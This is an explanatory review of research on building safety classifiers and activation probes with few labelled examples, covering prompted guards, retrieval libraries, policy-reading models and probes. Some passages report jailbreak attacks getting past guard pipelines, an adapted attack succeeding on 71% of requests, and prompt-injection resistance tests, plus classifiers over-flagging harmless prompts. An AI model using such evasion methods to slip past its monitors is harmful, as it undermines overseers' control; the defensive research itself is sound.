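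They then tested their classifiers on prompts from other sources without further training. They compared the classifiers with the same 8-billion-parameter model, which they had given instructions but had not trained for safety themselves. On the original dataset, the tuned classifiers scored between 78.0% and 84.6%, and the larger model between 76.8% and 78.9%. The larger model did better on WildJailbreak, a set of synthetic prompts that includes disguised harmful requests. It scored between 73.2% and 77.9% there, and the tuned classifiers between 54.5% and 69.6%, where 50% is chance. The tuned classifiers also flagged 27% to 66% of a set of harmless prompts chosen because they sound dangerous, compared with 2% to 3% for the larger model.

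These jailbreaks are static attacks, and the classifiers had thousands of training labels. Even so, a high score on texts like the training data was a poor predictor of performance on unfamiliar ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because the untuned model was twenty times larger, and a small model may have less general knowledge. For the classifiers that output a score directly, changing the threshold would not have fixed the problem, because they also ranked unsafe prompts above safe ones less reliably than the larger model did.

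## Experiments that put the examples in the prompt

Few-shot prompting involves no training, so an operator can revise the classifier by editing the prompt. In 2025, researchers from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute built a classifier by prompting an open-weight model with two examples. It let through fewer fixed attacks than any guard model they tested. Other teams select new examples for each text, which usually requires a labelled collection much larger than the handful in the prompt. Comparisons with models that apply a written policy without examples give some idea of how much the examples contribute.

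### From a chat model to a score

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, turned two open-weight chat models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, into classifiers by prompting alone. Both models are instruction-tuned, which means that their developers trained them to follow written requests. The prompt for checking users' requests has four parts:

1. The rule tells the model to decide whether a request seeks dangerous information. Only the effect of answering counts, and the model should ignore whatever the user writes about their role or purpose.
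2. The answer format is "yes" or "no" on the first line, followed by an explanation.
3. The labelled examples show texts with answers in that format.
4. The new text stands between tags that contain a random eight-character code. The code presumably makes it harder for a user to type a matching closing tag and pass off the rest of the message as instructions.

A second prompt of the same kind checks the main model's answers.

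Given this prompt, the model calculates a logit for every token in its vocabulary, a raw number for how well that token would continue the text. The classifier keeps only the logits of "yes" and "no" and applies a softmax, a function that turns logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)) = 1 / (1 + exp(z_no − z_yes)).

If "yes" has a logit of 18.5 and "no" has 20.5, the score is 1 / (1 + e²), or 0.119. "No" is more likely, but whether the text passes depends on the threshold.

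| z_yes | z_no | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.5 | 19.5 | 0.881 | Flag | Flag |
| 18.5 | 20.5 | 0.119 | Pass | Flag |
| 16.0 | 21.0 | 0.007 | Pass | Pass |

The logits in the table are invented, but McKenzie and colleagues did use a threshold of 0.047 for requests to their Gemma classifier. At that threshold the "yes" logit is 3 below the "no" logit, so the classifier flags some texts for which "no" is up to 20 times as likely as "yes". They used a lower threshold, 0.011, for the main model's answers. Relying on the classifier's written "yes" or "no" would amount to using a threshold of 0.5, which would raise fewer false alarms but miss more harmful texts.

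Putting the answer before the explanation also helps to avoid the extreme scores that Liu and colleagues got when their model reasoned first.

### Two examples against dedicated guard models

McKenzie and colleagues placed their classifiers around Qwen3-14B, an open-weight chat model, and compared them with four guard models in the same position. They ran three published static attacks on two sets of harmful requests: StrongREJECT, which has 313 requests on a broad range of topics, and ClearHarm, whose requests have no innocent use and could lead to severe harm. Each attack tried each request repeatedly and counted as successful on that request if any attempt succeeded. An attempt succeeded only if a judge model, GPT-4o, gave the answer full marks for being specific and convincing.

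The table shows the success rate of whichever attack worked best against each classifier.

| Classifier around Qwen3-14B | StrongREJECT | ClearHarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B, two examples | 12% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 24% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B, two examples | 33% | 9% |
| WildGuard | 41% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47% | 77% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57% | 84% |

The most interesting comparison is with ShieldGemma, which Google fine-tuned from the same Gemma 2 9B model. Attackers got about 38 StrongREJECT requests past the prompted version and about 75 past ShieldGemma.

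The static comparison does not show that two labelled examples can replace a training set. The prompt's rule closely matched the test, since it asked about dangerous information and told the model to disregard the user's framing, whereas ShieldGemma's developers trained it for their own set of policies. The comparison also did not include a version of the prompt without examples. McKenzie and colleagues wrote one but used it for a different experiment, so the two examples may have contributed a lot or almost nothing. The choice of model clearly mattered, because the same prompt on Qwen3 8B let through almost three times as many StrongREJECT requests.

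The thresholds also favoured the defence. The team set them so that every pipeline refused 15% of harmless queries, a rate they call impractically high for most applications. The classifiers could easily rank differently if they refused only 1% of harmless queries, because each would need a much higher threshold.

To find the thresholds, the team scored 4,000 harmless queries and the main model's answers to them. They then chose a pair of thresholds that kept total refusals under 15% and split those refusals as evenly as possible between the two classifiers. An operator could estimate a rate as high as 15% with far fewer texts, since 400 would give a margin of error of about 3.5 points. But at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, even 4,000 texts would leave only four above the threshold. Almost all the labelled texts for a realistic version of this classifier would therefore be harmless.

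An attack that the same team adapted to the Gemma classifier, however, succeeded on 71% of ClearHarm requests.

### Five to 25 examples of a specialised policy

Most chat models have some idea of what makes a request dangerous, but applying some policies also requires medical or legal knowledge. *Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) studied South Korea's rules on online posts about suicide, some of which are illegal there. The classifier had to sort posts into five categories: illegal, harmful, potentially harmful, harmless and unrelated.

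Such posts are distressing to read and need expert judgement, so the team kept the dataset small. Two medical professionals labelled each of 452 posts, and another psychiatrist helped settle disagreements. The team set aside 50 posts, ten per category, to use as examples and tested the models on the other 402. Each prompt contained a written policy with 25 subcategories, plus up to five examples per category drawn at random from the 50. The open-weight models couldn't follow the instructions well enough in Korean, so the team tested them on a machine translation into English.

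The table gives macro-F1 scores, in percent, averaged over the five categories.

| Model and language | No examples | Five examples per category |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B (open-weight), English | 21.0 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4, English | 46.4 | 52.6 |
| GPT-4, Korean | 57.4 | 58.1 |

With no examples, the small open-weight models classified posts poorly from the long written policy. Zephyr-7B was slightly better than chance, a second model answered more or less at random, and a third assigned most posts to the same few categories. Adding twenty-five examples raised Zephyr-7B to about the level of GPT-3.5, but improved GPT-4's score on the original Korean posts by less than a point. The examples seem to have helped most when a model couldn't apply the written policy without them.

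Translation also removed some of the evidence. For instance, it replaced the name of a specific drug with "sleeping pill", and Park and colleagues found 12 posts in which it garbled abbreviations that people use to avoid moderation. That may be why examples helped GPT-4 more in English than in Korean.

A macro-F1 of 37.5% is too low for automatic blocking, and the team intended the classifier to support human moderators. The results also varied between draws of examples. Longchat, one of the open-weight models, had a standard error of about four points on illegal posts, which the team interpreted as sensitivity to the particular examples in its prompt.

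Adding detail to the written policy made about as much difference as adding examples. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 had a macro-F1 of 18.9% when given only the category names and 35.8% when given descriptions of every category and subcategory. Developing these descriptions still required labelling. The medical professionals labelled posts in three rounds and revised the policy after each one, splitting and merging subcategories as they found cases that didn't fit.

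The order of the policy's categories also mattered. Listing them from most to least harmful, instead of in random order, raised recall on illegal posts from 37% to 59%. F1 rose only from 33.8% to 35.8%, which implies that precision fell from about 31% to 26%. GPT-3.5 labelled more posts illegal, often wrongly, much as it would with a lower threshold. A team that rewrites its prompt should therefore measure the false alarm rate again and reset the threshold, even if the policy's meaning hasn't changed.

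### Examples chosen to match the text

Five random examples helped little in Balashankar and colleagues' experiments, perhaps partly because a random example may have nothing to do with the text the model has to classify. The alternative is to search a labelled pool for examples that suit each new text.

In *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms*, Bonagiri, Li and colleagues (2025) put between 8 and 14 labelled examples in each prompt and had models classify YouTube videos as harmful or harmless from the title alone. The harms included misinformation, clickbait, hate and addictive content such as gambling. The pool of examples and the test set both came from 3,000 labelled videos, half of them harmful.

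They used coverage-based selection, which picks examples that together match as many aspects of the new text as possible. For a video title that promises easy money from an online casino, a plain similarity search might return eight gambling videos. A coverage-based search puts little weight on aspects that earlier picks already match, so after a few gambling videos it would look for ones about get-rich-quick schemes. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of individual words in context, was the best of the three similarity measures the team compared.

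The table gives accuracy on this balanced test. For the two rows for open-weight models, the prompt also included a machine-written caption of the video's thumbnail.

| Model | No examples | With selected examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, title only | 69% | 78% |
| Mistral-7B, title and caption | 63% | 72% |
| Llama2-13B, title and caption | 68% | 70% |

Eight examples worked as well as 14 for GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because a short title has only a few aspects to cover. Bonagiri and colleagues also found that requiring half the examples to be harmful and half harmless generally lowered accuracy. The two GPT models did better when the most similar example came last, just before the new title, but Mistral and Llama did better with the examples in the order the search picked them, so a prompt that works well on one model may need reordering for another.

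Adding definitions of the harms to GPT-4o-mini's prompt raised accuracy by at most 0.37 points, whereas definitions had a large effect in the suicide study. The difference may be because the prompts here already contained well-matched examples, and because clickbait takes less explaining to a chat model than Korean law does.

These scores may favour the GPT classifiers over the open-weight ones, because the correct label for each video was the majority view of experts, crowdworkers and a GPT model. The team also reports that the prompted models beat Perspective API, whose accuracy was 50%. But Perspective flagged almost every video (98% recall, 50% precision), and a higher threshold might have improved its accuracy. Each prompt contains eight examples, but the method needs more labels than that, because someone has to label the whole pool before a search can find the right eight.

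### An editable library of labelled cases

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues at Meta, 2024) describes a system that checks prompts for image generators using a labelled library that moderators can edit. Each entry holds a prompt, its label, a short explanation written by a larger model, and an embedding (a vector that represents the prompt's meaning). For every new prompt, the system finds the two nearest safe entries and the two nearest unsafe ones, then gives all four to a classifier built on Llama 3 8B along with the new prompt. The score is the probability that the classifier's first token is "unsafe".

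An operator who discovers a new kind of violation can add a few entries, and the change takes effect within minutes or hours. According to Chen and colleagues, retraining a model usually takes days to weeks.

As tested, Class-RAG needs many labels. The researchers first fine-tuned the classifier on 61,128 labelled prompts to teach it to use retrieved examples, and its original library held 7,050 entries. In the experiment closest to the few-label problem, they then applied the classifier to two unfamiliar datasets and changed only the library. The original library was nearly useless on one of these, I2P++. The table shows how the score changed as they added entries from the new datasets. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the original prompts and eight sets of altered copies with typing errors, split words and similar changes.

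| New library entries | Score on I2P++ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.235 |
| 212 | 0.501 |
| 425 | 0.554 |
| 850 | 0.577 |
| 1,691 | 0.677 |

The first 212 entries produced about 60% of the total improvement, with no retraining. On the other dataset, where the classifier already did well, the full set of new entries raised the score from 0.914 to 0.974. The first few examples in each prompt also produced the largest gain. With the full library, the I2P++ score was 0.303 with no examples, 0.632 with two, 0.677 with four and 0.721 with eight.

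These figures probably overstate how well a small library works. The team chose 212 representative entries from about 9,300 labelled prompts by clustering the safe and unsafe prompts separately and keeping the prompt at the centre of each cluster. An operator with only 212 labels couldn't make that selection. In addition, the harmless texts in I2P++ are photograph captions, which the team assumed to be safe, while the harmful ones are prompts for image generators. Once the library contained captions marked as safe, the classifier may have learned to recognise captions as much as harm.

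To test how closely the classifier followed its examples, Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the original library and removed the explanations. The classifier then changed its decision on more than 99% of the safe prompts, calling them unsafe, but on only 12% of the unsafe prompts. They attribute this difference to Llama 3's earlier safety training. An operator can therefore add entries to make the system block almost anything, but new entries are much less effective at stopping it from blocking something. For example, a school whose classifier refuses biology questions might add dozens of them as safe examples and see little change.

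Retrieval improved robustness modestly. On unaltered prompts from the training dataset, Class-RAG and a version without retrieval both had perfect scores. When the team included the typing errors and other alterations, Class-RAG averaged 0.938 and the version without retrieval 0.908. On concepts absent from the training data, the scores were closer, at 0.920 and 0.915. The alterations were generated by software, so the test provides little evidence of how well the classifier would handle a person who keeps rewording a prompt until it passes.

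A later comparison in *Case as Judge* (2026) includes both fixed and retrieved examples. The figures in the table are averages over five labels (safe, sexual, hate, violence and shocking).

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 52% | 52% |
| Prompt with fixed examples | 68% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning | 82% | 82% |
| Llama Guard | 84% | 84% |
| Class-RAG | 85% | 85% |
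| Vote among 16 retrieved cases | 90% | 90% |

Fixed examples raised the prompted classifier's score by about 16 points here, but it was still well behind the fine-tuned one. Class-RAG was only about three points ahead of fine-tuning, which suggests that its own fine-tuning accounts for much of its lead over fixed examples. *Case as Judge* proposes the method in the last row, which finds the 16 most similar labelled cases and counts their labels, with no language model making the final decision. If that result holds up elsewhere, a good search over enough labelled cases may account for most of the performance that people attribute to the model reading them. One component of the method still needs training in advance, and the vote can only work if the library contains enough cases close to the new text.

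### A written policy and no examples

A well-written policy can also replace some examples, because each line covers many cases that an operator would otherwise have to illustrate one by one. A policy prompt reproduced in *CourtGuard* (2026) lists violating and allowed content under each category. Under specialised advice, for instance, it forbids recommending a medical treatment without mentioning uncertainty or suggesting a professional, but allows general educational information.

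OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, to classify content using a written policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a conventional classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples. gpt-oss-safeguard reasons in writing about how the policy applies to the content before giving a decision. OpenAI recommends the model when a policy changes often or when developers have too few examples to train a good classifier.

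OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares these models with the general-purpose gpt-oss models they were trained from. In the internal test, each model received several policies at once and had to label the content correctly under all of them.

| Model | All policies correct (internal test) | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
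|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

Training on policies improved the internal score by 11 to 14 points but the F1 scores by only 3 or 4. The public sets cover familiar kinds of harm, so a general-purpose model may already do reasonably well on them without special training. Model size made little difference, and the 20-billion-parameter version matched or beat the larger one on both public sets.

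These models were given no examples in the prompt, but they may still have needed many labels in training. OpenAI first developed the method for an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding the model for matching human experts' judgements. An operator who writes a new policy for gpt-oss-safeguard benefits from labels that OpenAI collected for other policies, as in what Perez and colleagues call multi-distribution few-shot learning. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is too slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content. For its own services, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content needs the slower check. Even so, safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches.

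Another problem for any classifier that takes its rule and the user's text in the same prompt is that the text may contain instructions of its own. McKenzie and colleagues told their model to ignore such instructions. OpenAI tested something similar in a chat setting, where a system message forbade a certain phrase and a user's message tried to make the model write it. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard resisted in 51% of cases, compared with 64% for the model it came from. The larger safeguard model resisted in 73%, compared with 78% for its original. Training the models to apply policies did not make them better at ignoring this kind of instruction. However, OpenAI doesn't recommend using them for chat, and the test didn't measure how often a planted instruction would change a moderation decision.

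Published scores for policy-reading models also depend on who wrote the policy. gpt-oss-safeguard has no default policy, so *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a competing guard model, had to supply one to include it in a comparison. A low score in such a test could reflect a poor policy or a poor model.

Models still struggle to apply complicated policies. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten general-purpose models and five guard models on 1,000 conversations with policies written for specific applications. GPT-5.5, the best of them, identified exactly the right set of violated rules in 54.0% of cases when it could consider each rule separately. Its score fell to 35.3% when rules depended on one another and to 12.9% when the policy used an unfamiliar framework. This measure is strict, because a model that correctly blocks a text but names one extra rule gets no credit. Organising the policy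 text better improved the results.

Only a few experiments have compared policies with examples on the same models. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) tested a program that researches a topic on the web, extracts rules and organises them into a policy. In all five domains tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B classified content more accurately with this policy than with a short definition or human-written examples. Average F1 rose from 0.752 to 0.792 on Llama and from 0.810 to 0.831 on Qwen. The advantage was largest for violence, harassment and self-harm, where people are more likely to disagree about what counts.

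*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found a smaller difference between policy text and examples on posts that combine text and images. With the best version of each method, F1 scores were similar, at about 0.6 for Gemini 3.5 and 0.5 for the open-weight Gemma 4. Both methods beat a prompt that only defined the labels, but policy text helped more consistently, and the open-weight Qwen models did worse with examples than with a policy. Prototypical examples worked best, while examples chosen for their context led models to flag too many posts under categories such as rudeness.

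Classification was also much slower with examples in the prompt than with the full written policy, because the model has to process all the examples again for every post. Gemma 4 classified about ten posts a minute with examples and roughly 65 with the policy.

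## Experiments that read a model's internal activations

An activation probe adds very little computation to running a chatbot, because it reuses activations that the main model already computes. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's internal states contain, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts, and later adapted them into safety monitors. The simplest kind requires estimating only a direction and a threshold. In June 2026, researchers found that one or two labelled examples per class often improved the threshold for a new language. But in two studies from October 2026, probes performed much worse on prompts with misleading wording, and moving the threshold could not fix most of the errors.

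### A direction and a threshold

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a vector for every token, called an activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, an activation has 4,096 numbers. To get a single vector h(x) for a text x, the builder picks a layer and takes the activation at the last token, or an average over several tokens. The builder then runs the labelled examples through the model and averages the vectors of the harmful ones (μ_H) and of the harmless ones (μ_N). The direction from the harmless average to the harmful one is

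v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖,

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector, so v has length one. The score of a new text is its projection on this direction,

s(x) = h(x) · v,

which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The probe flags the text when s(x) is at least τ.

Suppose each example's activations were only two numbers, and the builder has two harmful examples, at (4, 5) and (6, 5), and two harmless ones, at (1, 2) and (3, 0). The averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1). Dividing their difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average scores 7.0 and the harmless average 2.0, so the threshold halfway between them is 4.5.

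| Text | h(x) | Score | Decision at 4.5 | Score after shift | Decision at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful example 1 | (4, 5) | 6.4 | Flag | 4.2 | Pass |
| Harmful example 2 | (6, 5) | 7.6 | Flag | 5.4 | Flag |
| Harmless example 1 | (1, 2) | 2.2 | Pass | 0.0 | Pass |
| Harmless example 2 | (3, 0) | 1.8 | Pass | −0.4 | Pass |
| New text A | (4, 3) | 4.8 | Flag | 2.6 | Pass |
| New text B | (5, 1) | 3.8 | Pass | 1.6 | Pass |

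The last two columns show what would happen if the same texts were in another language and every activation were lower by (1, 2). Every score falls by 2.2, so their order doesn't change, but the probe now misses harmful example 1 and new text A. One labelled example of each class in the new language is enough to fix this. With the threshold at 2.1, halfway between harmful example 1 (4.2) and harmless example 1 (0.0), all six decisions are the same as before the shift.

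As with parameter-efficient tuning, a few labels can be enough when the model already represents the distinction. The builder only has to estimate a direction that separates the classes and a threshold along it, and the threshold is much easier to estimate. Suppose that texts within a class vary independently in each of d coordinates, with standard deviation σ. With n examples per class, the estimated difference between the class averages has an expected squared error of 2dσ²/n. A threshold halfway between the averages along a known direction has an expected squared error of σ²/(2n). For d = 4,096, the first error is 16,384 times the second. Real activations don't fit these assumptions exactly, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it shows why it helps to take the direction from existing data and use the new labels to set the threshold.

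Many probes use logistic regression instead, which looks for the direction that best separates the training texts. With few labels, it finds nearly the same direction. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared the two directions by their cosine, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. For probes that read the last token of a request, the cosine was 0.975 with 100 examples per class and 0.32 with 2,000.

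### Moving the threshold for a new language

Chat models refuse harmful requests much less often in languages that are rare on the web. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three open-weight models in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the ten languages that each make up more than 1% of the archive, and 43.9% in the six that each make up less than 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

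One possible explanation is that the models don't detect harm in the low-resource languages. To test this, the team calculated a harmfulness direction from prompts in the ten well-resourced languages and used it to score prompts in the others. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including several where the model rarely refused. But harmful prompts in the low-resource languages tended to score lower, as in the shifted columns above, so thresholds from the well-resourced languages often worked poorly, especially on Qwen and Llama.

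The team then recalibrated the threshold for each low-resource language. They drew b harmful and b harmless prompts in that language, chose the threshold with the best F1 on those prompts, and kept it fixed for the test. They repeated this with ten random seeds. Recalibrating with one or two prompts per class often improved F1 on the test prompts. With so few examples, a new direction calculated from the target language alone usually did worse than the borrowed one, though it improved as labels were added.

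The researchers' best classifier used logistic regression to combine scores from ten directions, derived from the ten well-resourced languages. As a control, they also calibrated a threshold on a random direction. This control is important because a classifier that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 0.70 on the test set, which had 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per language. The ten-direction classifier beat the random direction on all three models whenever it had any examples in the target language.

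The F1 scores below are averages over the six low-resource languages and over label budgets from 0 to 64 examples per class. The last column is the share of harmful prompts in those languages that the ten-direction classifier flagged after calibration with 32 examples per class.

| Model | Refusals, well-resourced languages | Refusals, low-resource languages | F1, one direction | F1, ten directions | Harmful prompts flagged |
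|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% | 0.866 | 0.895 | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% | 0.781 | 0.815 | 84.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% | 0.680 | 0.720 | 67.9% |

The method worked well on Gemma, and it hardly mattered which low-resource language the examples came from. Aziz and colleagues measured an average F1 of 0.912 when they calibrated and tested on the same language, and 0.908 when the languages differed. On Llama, the averages in the table are close to the score from flagging everything, partly because they include the results without any target-language labels. Llama's F1 was 0.804 with calibration on the target language and 0.628 with calibration on a different one. To find out which of these cases applies, an operator will need labelled test prompts in the target language, probably more than the method itself requires.

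Nearly all the prompts in the main experiment were translated from English with Google Translate. The team also tested the classifiers on IndoSafety, where native speakers wrote or edited the harmful prompts in Indonesian and related regional languages. With one example per class, the best balanced accuracy was 0.902 on Gemma, 0.893 on Qwen and 0.713 on Llama.

Besides the handful of labels in the target language, the method needs several hundred labelled prompts, translated into ten languages, to produce the directions it borrows. Perez and colleagues would again call this multi-distribution few-shot learning. The task was also fairly easy, because the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset and rarely sounded dangerous.

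Aziz and colleagues built the classifier to make the models refuse more. They added the harmfulness direction to the model's activations when the classifier flagged a prompt, and removed the direction when it didn't. With 32 examples per class, the refusal rate across the six languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful prompts and from 9.9% to 12.7% for harmless ones. The classifier had flagged two thirds of the harmful prompts that Qwen still answered. An operator could avoid those failures by blocking flagged prompts outright.

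### A few violations and many harmless texts

When an operator has no existing direction to reuse, adding harmless texts to the training set can partly make up for having few examples of violations. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers with only 1 to 10 positive examples. They compared balanced training sets with sets that also contained every available negative example (1,750 harmless emails or 340 honest answers). For the linear probes, they weighted the examples so that the positives and negatives had equal total weight.

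Using all the negatives raised the AUC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. Recall at a 1% false alarm rate rose by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain in AUC almost disappeared. Larger models needed fewer positive examples in most comparisons. Doubling the spam examples with variants written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse.

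Unlike most of the tuning experiments, this one used no validation set for its main results, so the label counts are close to what an operator would need. However, Tyagi and Heimersheim removed the emails that the model misjudged when asked directly whether they were spam. Their scores therefore apply only to cases the model could already get right. When they tried the spam probes on text messages, the extra negatives reduced recall at a 1% false alarm rate by 3.1 points, which suggests that the probes had partly learned what harmless emails look like. Both tasks also differ considerably from detecting harmful requests.

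In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o, then added a small number of examples from real use. The probes used Llama 3.3 70B's activations to detect conversations, such as those involving medical advice, in which the model's answer could have serious real-world consequences. The team tested the probes on existing datasets, including medical notes and requests involving tools. Adding only 32 labelled examples from these datasets, half of them high-stakes, improved the AUC. With more examples, the probes outperformed Llama 3.3 70B prompted to act as the classifier. The synthetic data still helped when the probes had 256 examples from the test domains.

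The simplest type of probe, which averages the activations over all tokens, did best on small training sets. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, did slightly better overall but needed more examples. Probes learned from fewer examples than a fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B did.

GPT-4o also labelled the test datasets, and the team discarded cases it rated as ambiguous, so these tests are easier than real traffic. Even on these tests, at a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe trained on synthetic data detected only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. If one conversation in a hundred were high-stakes, about 30% of the probe's flags would be correct. The probe required about a millionth of the computation of a separate language model, and McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues suggest using it as a first filter before a more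 compute-intensive classifier. Cunningham and colleagues use probes in roughly this way in production.

### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

For comparison, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a probe on far more data in *Safety Beyond the Interface*. The probe was a neural network with 12.6 million parameters, trained on the final-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B. It had an F1 of 99.1% on roughly 100,000 plainly worded prompts from WildJailbreak, 80% of which they used for training. It scored 82.7% on BeaverTails, a set of about 364,000 questions and answers, and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0, which has 26,000 interactions. On AEGIS 2.0, the guard models WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 scored 81.9% and 77.3%.

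A probe may not need so much data. With only 100 examples per class, the probes built by Mishra and colleagues had an AUC of at least 0.998 on new prompts from their training sources. Harmful and harmless prompts are apparently easy to separate when they resemble the training data. Khatri and colleagues tested each probe on the dataset it had learned from, which gave it an advantage over guard models trained on other data. They also left out WildJailbreak's disguised requests.

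Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained logistic regression probes on a harder set of prompts, XSTest, which contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, one safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a person. He tested the probes on types of XSTest prompts held out of training, then on OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful. For comparison, he trained a classifier on short sequences of letters in the prompts instead of activations.

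| Classifier | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench | Harmful-sounding but harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Letter sequences only | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |

On XSTest, the probes clearly responded to more than alarming words. On OR-Bench, their lead over the text-only classifier shrank to 0.03 for the Llama probe and to between 0.06 and 0.11 for the two smaller Qwen probes, but the largest Qwen probe kept a lead of 0.20. At their default threshold, the probes caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so testing only on such instructions would not have revealed the false alarms on harmless prompts that sound harmful. Aziz and colleagues also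 took their harmless prompts from Alpaca, so it is hard to generalize their scores to more ambiguous requests.

Thresholds set on XSTest worked poorly on OR-Bench. Tsatsos set them to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, but they caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, which generally had lower scores. A few labelled OR-Bench prompts could correct for that shift, as labelled prompts did for the new languages, but they couldn't remove the overlap between the scores of toxic and harmless prompts. With an AUC of 0.669, a random toxic prompt scores below a random harmless one about a third of the time, so any threshold that catches most of the toxic prompts will also flag many harmless ones.

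The probes kept their ranking ability when the underlying model changed. Tsatsos applied each probe, without retraining it, to two successors of its model, a version tuned for chat and one trained to imitate the reasoning of a larger model. The change in AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and from −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. The difference-of-means direction had rotated by 17° to 35° in these successors, but much of that rotation may not have affected the probes, because a probe's score depends only on movement along its own direction. On the reasoning models, the transferred probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so an operator who updates a model can probably keep the probe but should check the threshold.

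Adding a short instruction to the input can help a probe detect malicious prompts on benchmarks it was not trained on. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) follows the user's text with a 29-token request to classify it, and trains the probe on the activation at the end of that request. Even a request to classify by a meaningless criterion improved how well the probe ranked malicious prompts above benign ones. Naming the real classes, malicious and benign, also improved recall at low false alarm rates on Llama and Gemma. The model does not need to process the user's text twice.

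### Probes and the model's own refusals

A chat model already refuses some harmful requests, so a probe is most useful if it detects ones that the model would answer. Mishra and colleagues tested this on 15 open-weight models with 38 combinations of probe, position and training set. They used 2,248 existing requests reworded to look like the opposite class. For instance, some harmful requests used slang, included a persuasive justification or appeared inside a jailbreak, and some harmless ones contained violent words. None of the rewordings targeted the probes, so these are static attacks.

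The models refused about 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32.1% of the harmful ones. For each model, the team set every probe's threshold so that the probe flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then counted the harmful prompts the probe flagged. Without this step, a probe could appear better just by flagging more prompts of both kinds.

These experiments used activations from the last token of the user's request and from the last token before the reply, which comes after a few fixed tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. The table shows the median share of harmful prompts caught. Latent Guard, a published method, compares a text's activations in every layer with the average activations for harmful and harmless texts.

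| Probe and position | 100 examples per class | 500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, end of request | 23.0% | 21.6% | 24.1% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 26.1% | 36.6% | 31.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before reply | 43.4% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Linear probe, just before reply | 40.3% | 35.8% | 30.1% |

No probe reading activations at the end of the request had a clear advantage over the model's refusals. The linear probe with 500 examples per class was clearly ahead on five models and clearly behind on four, although it looks better in the table. With 2,000 examples per class, a classifier built on a general-purpose text embedding caught 32.7%, about the same as the linear probe. Llama Guard 3, which didn't read the models' activations, caught 39.5%.

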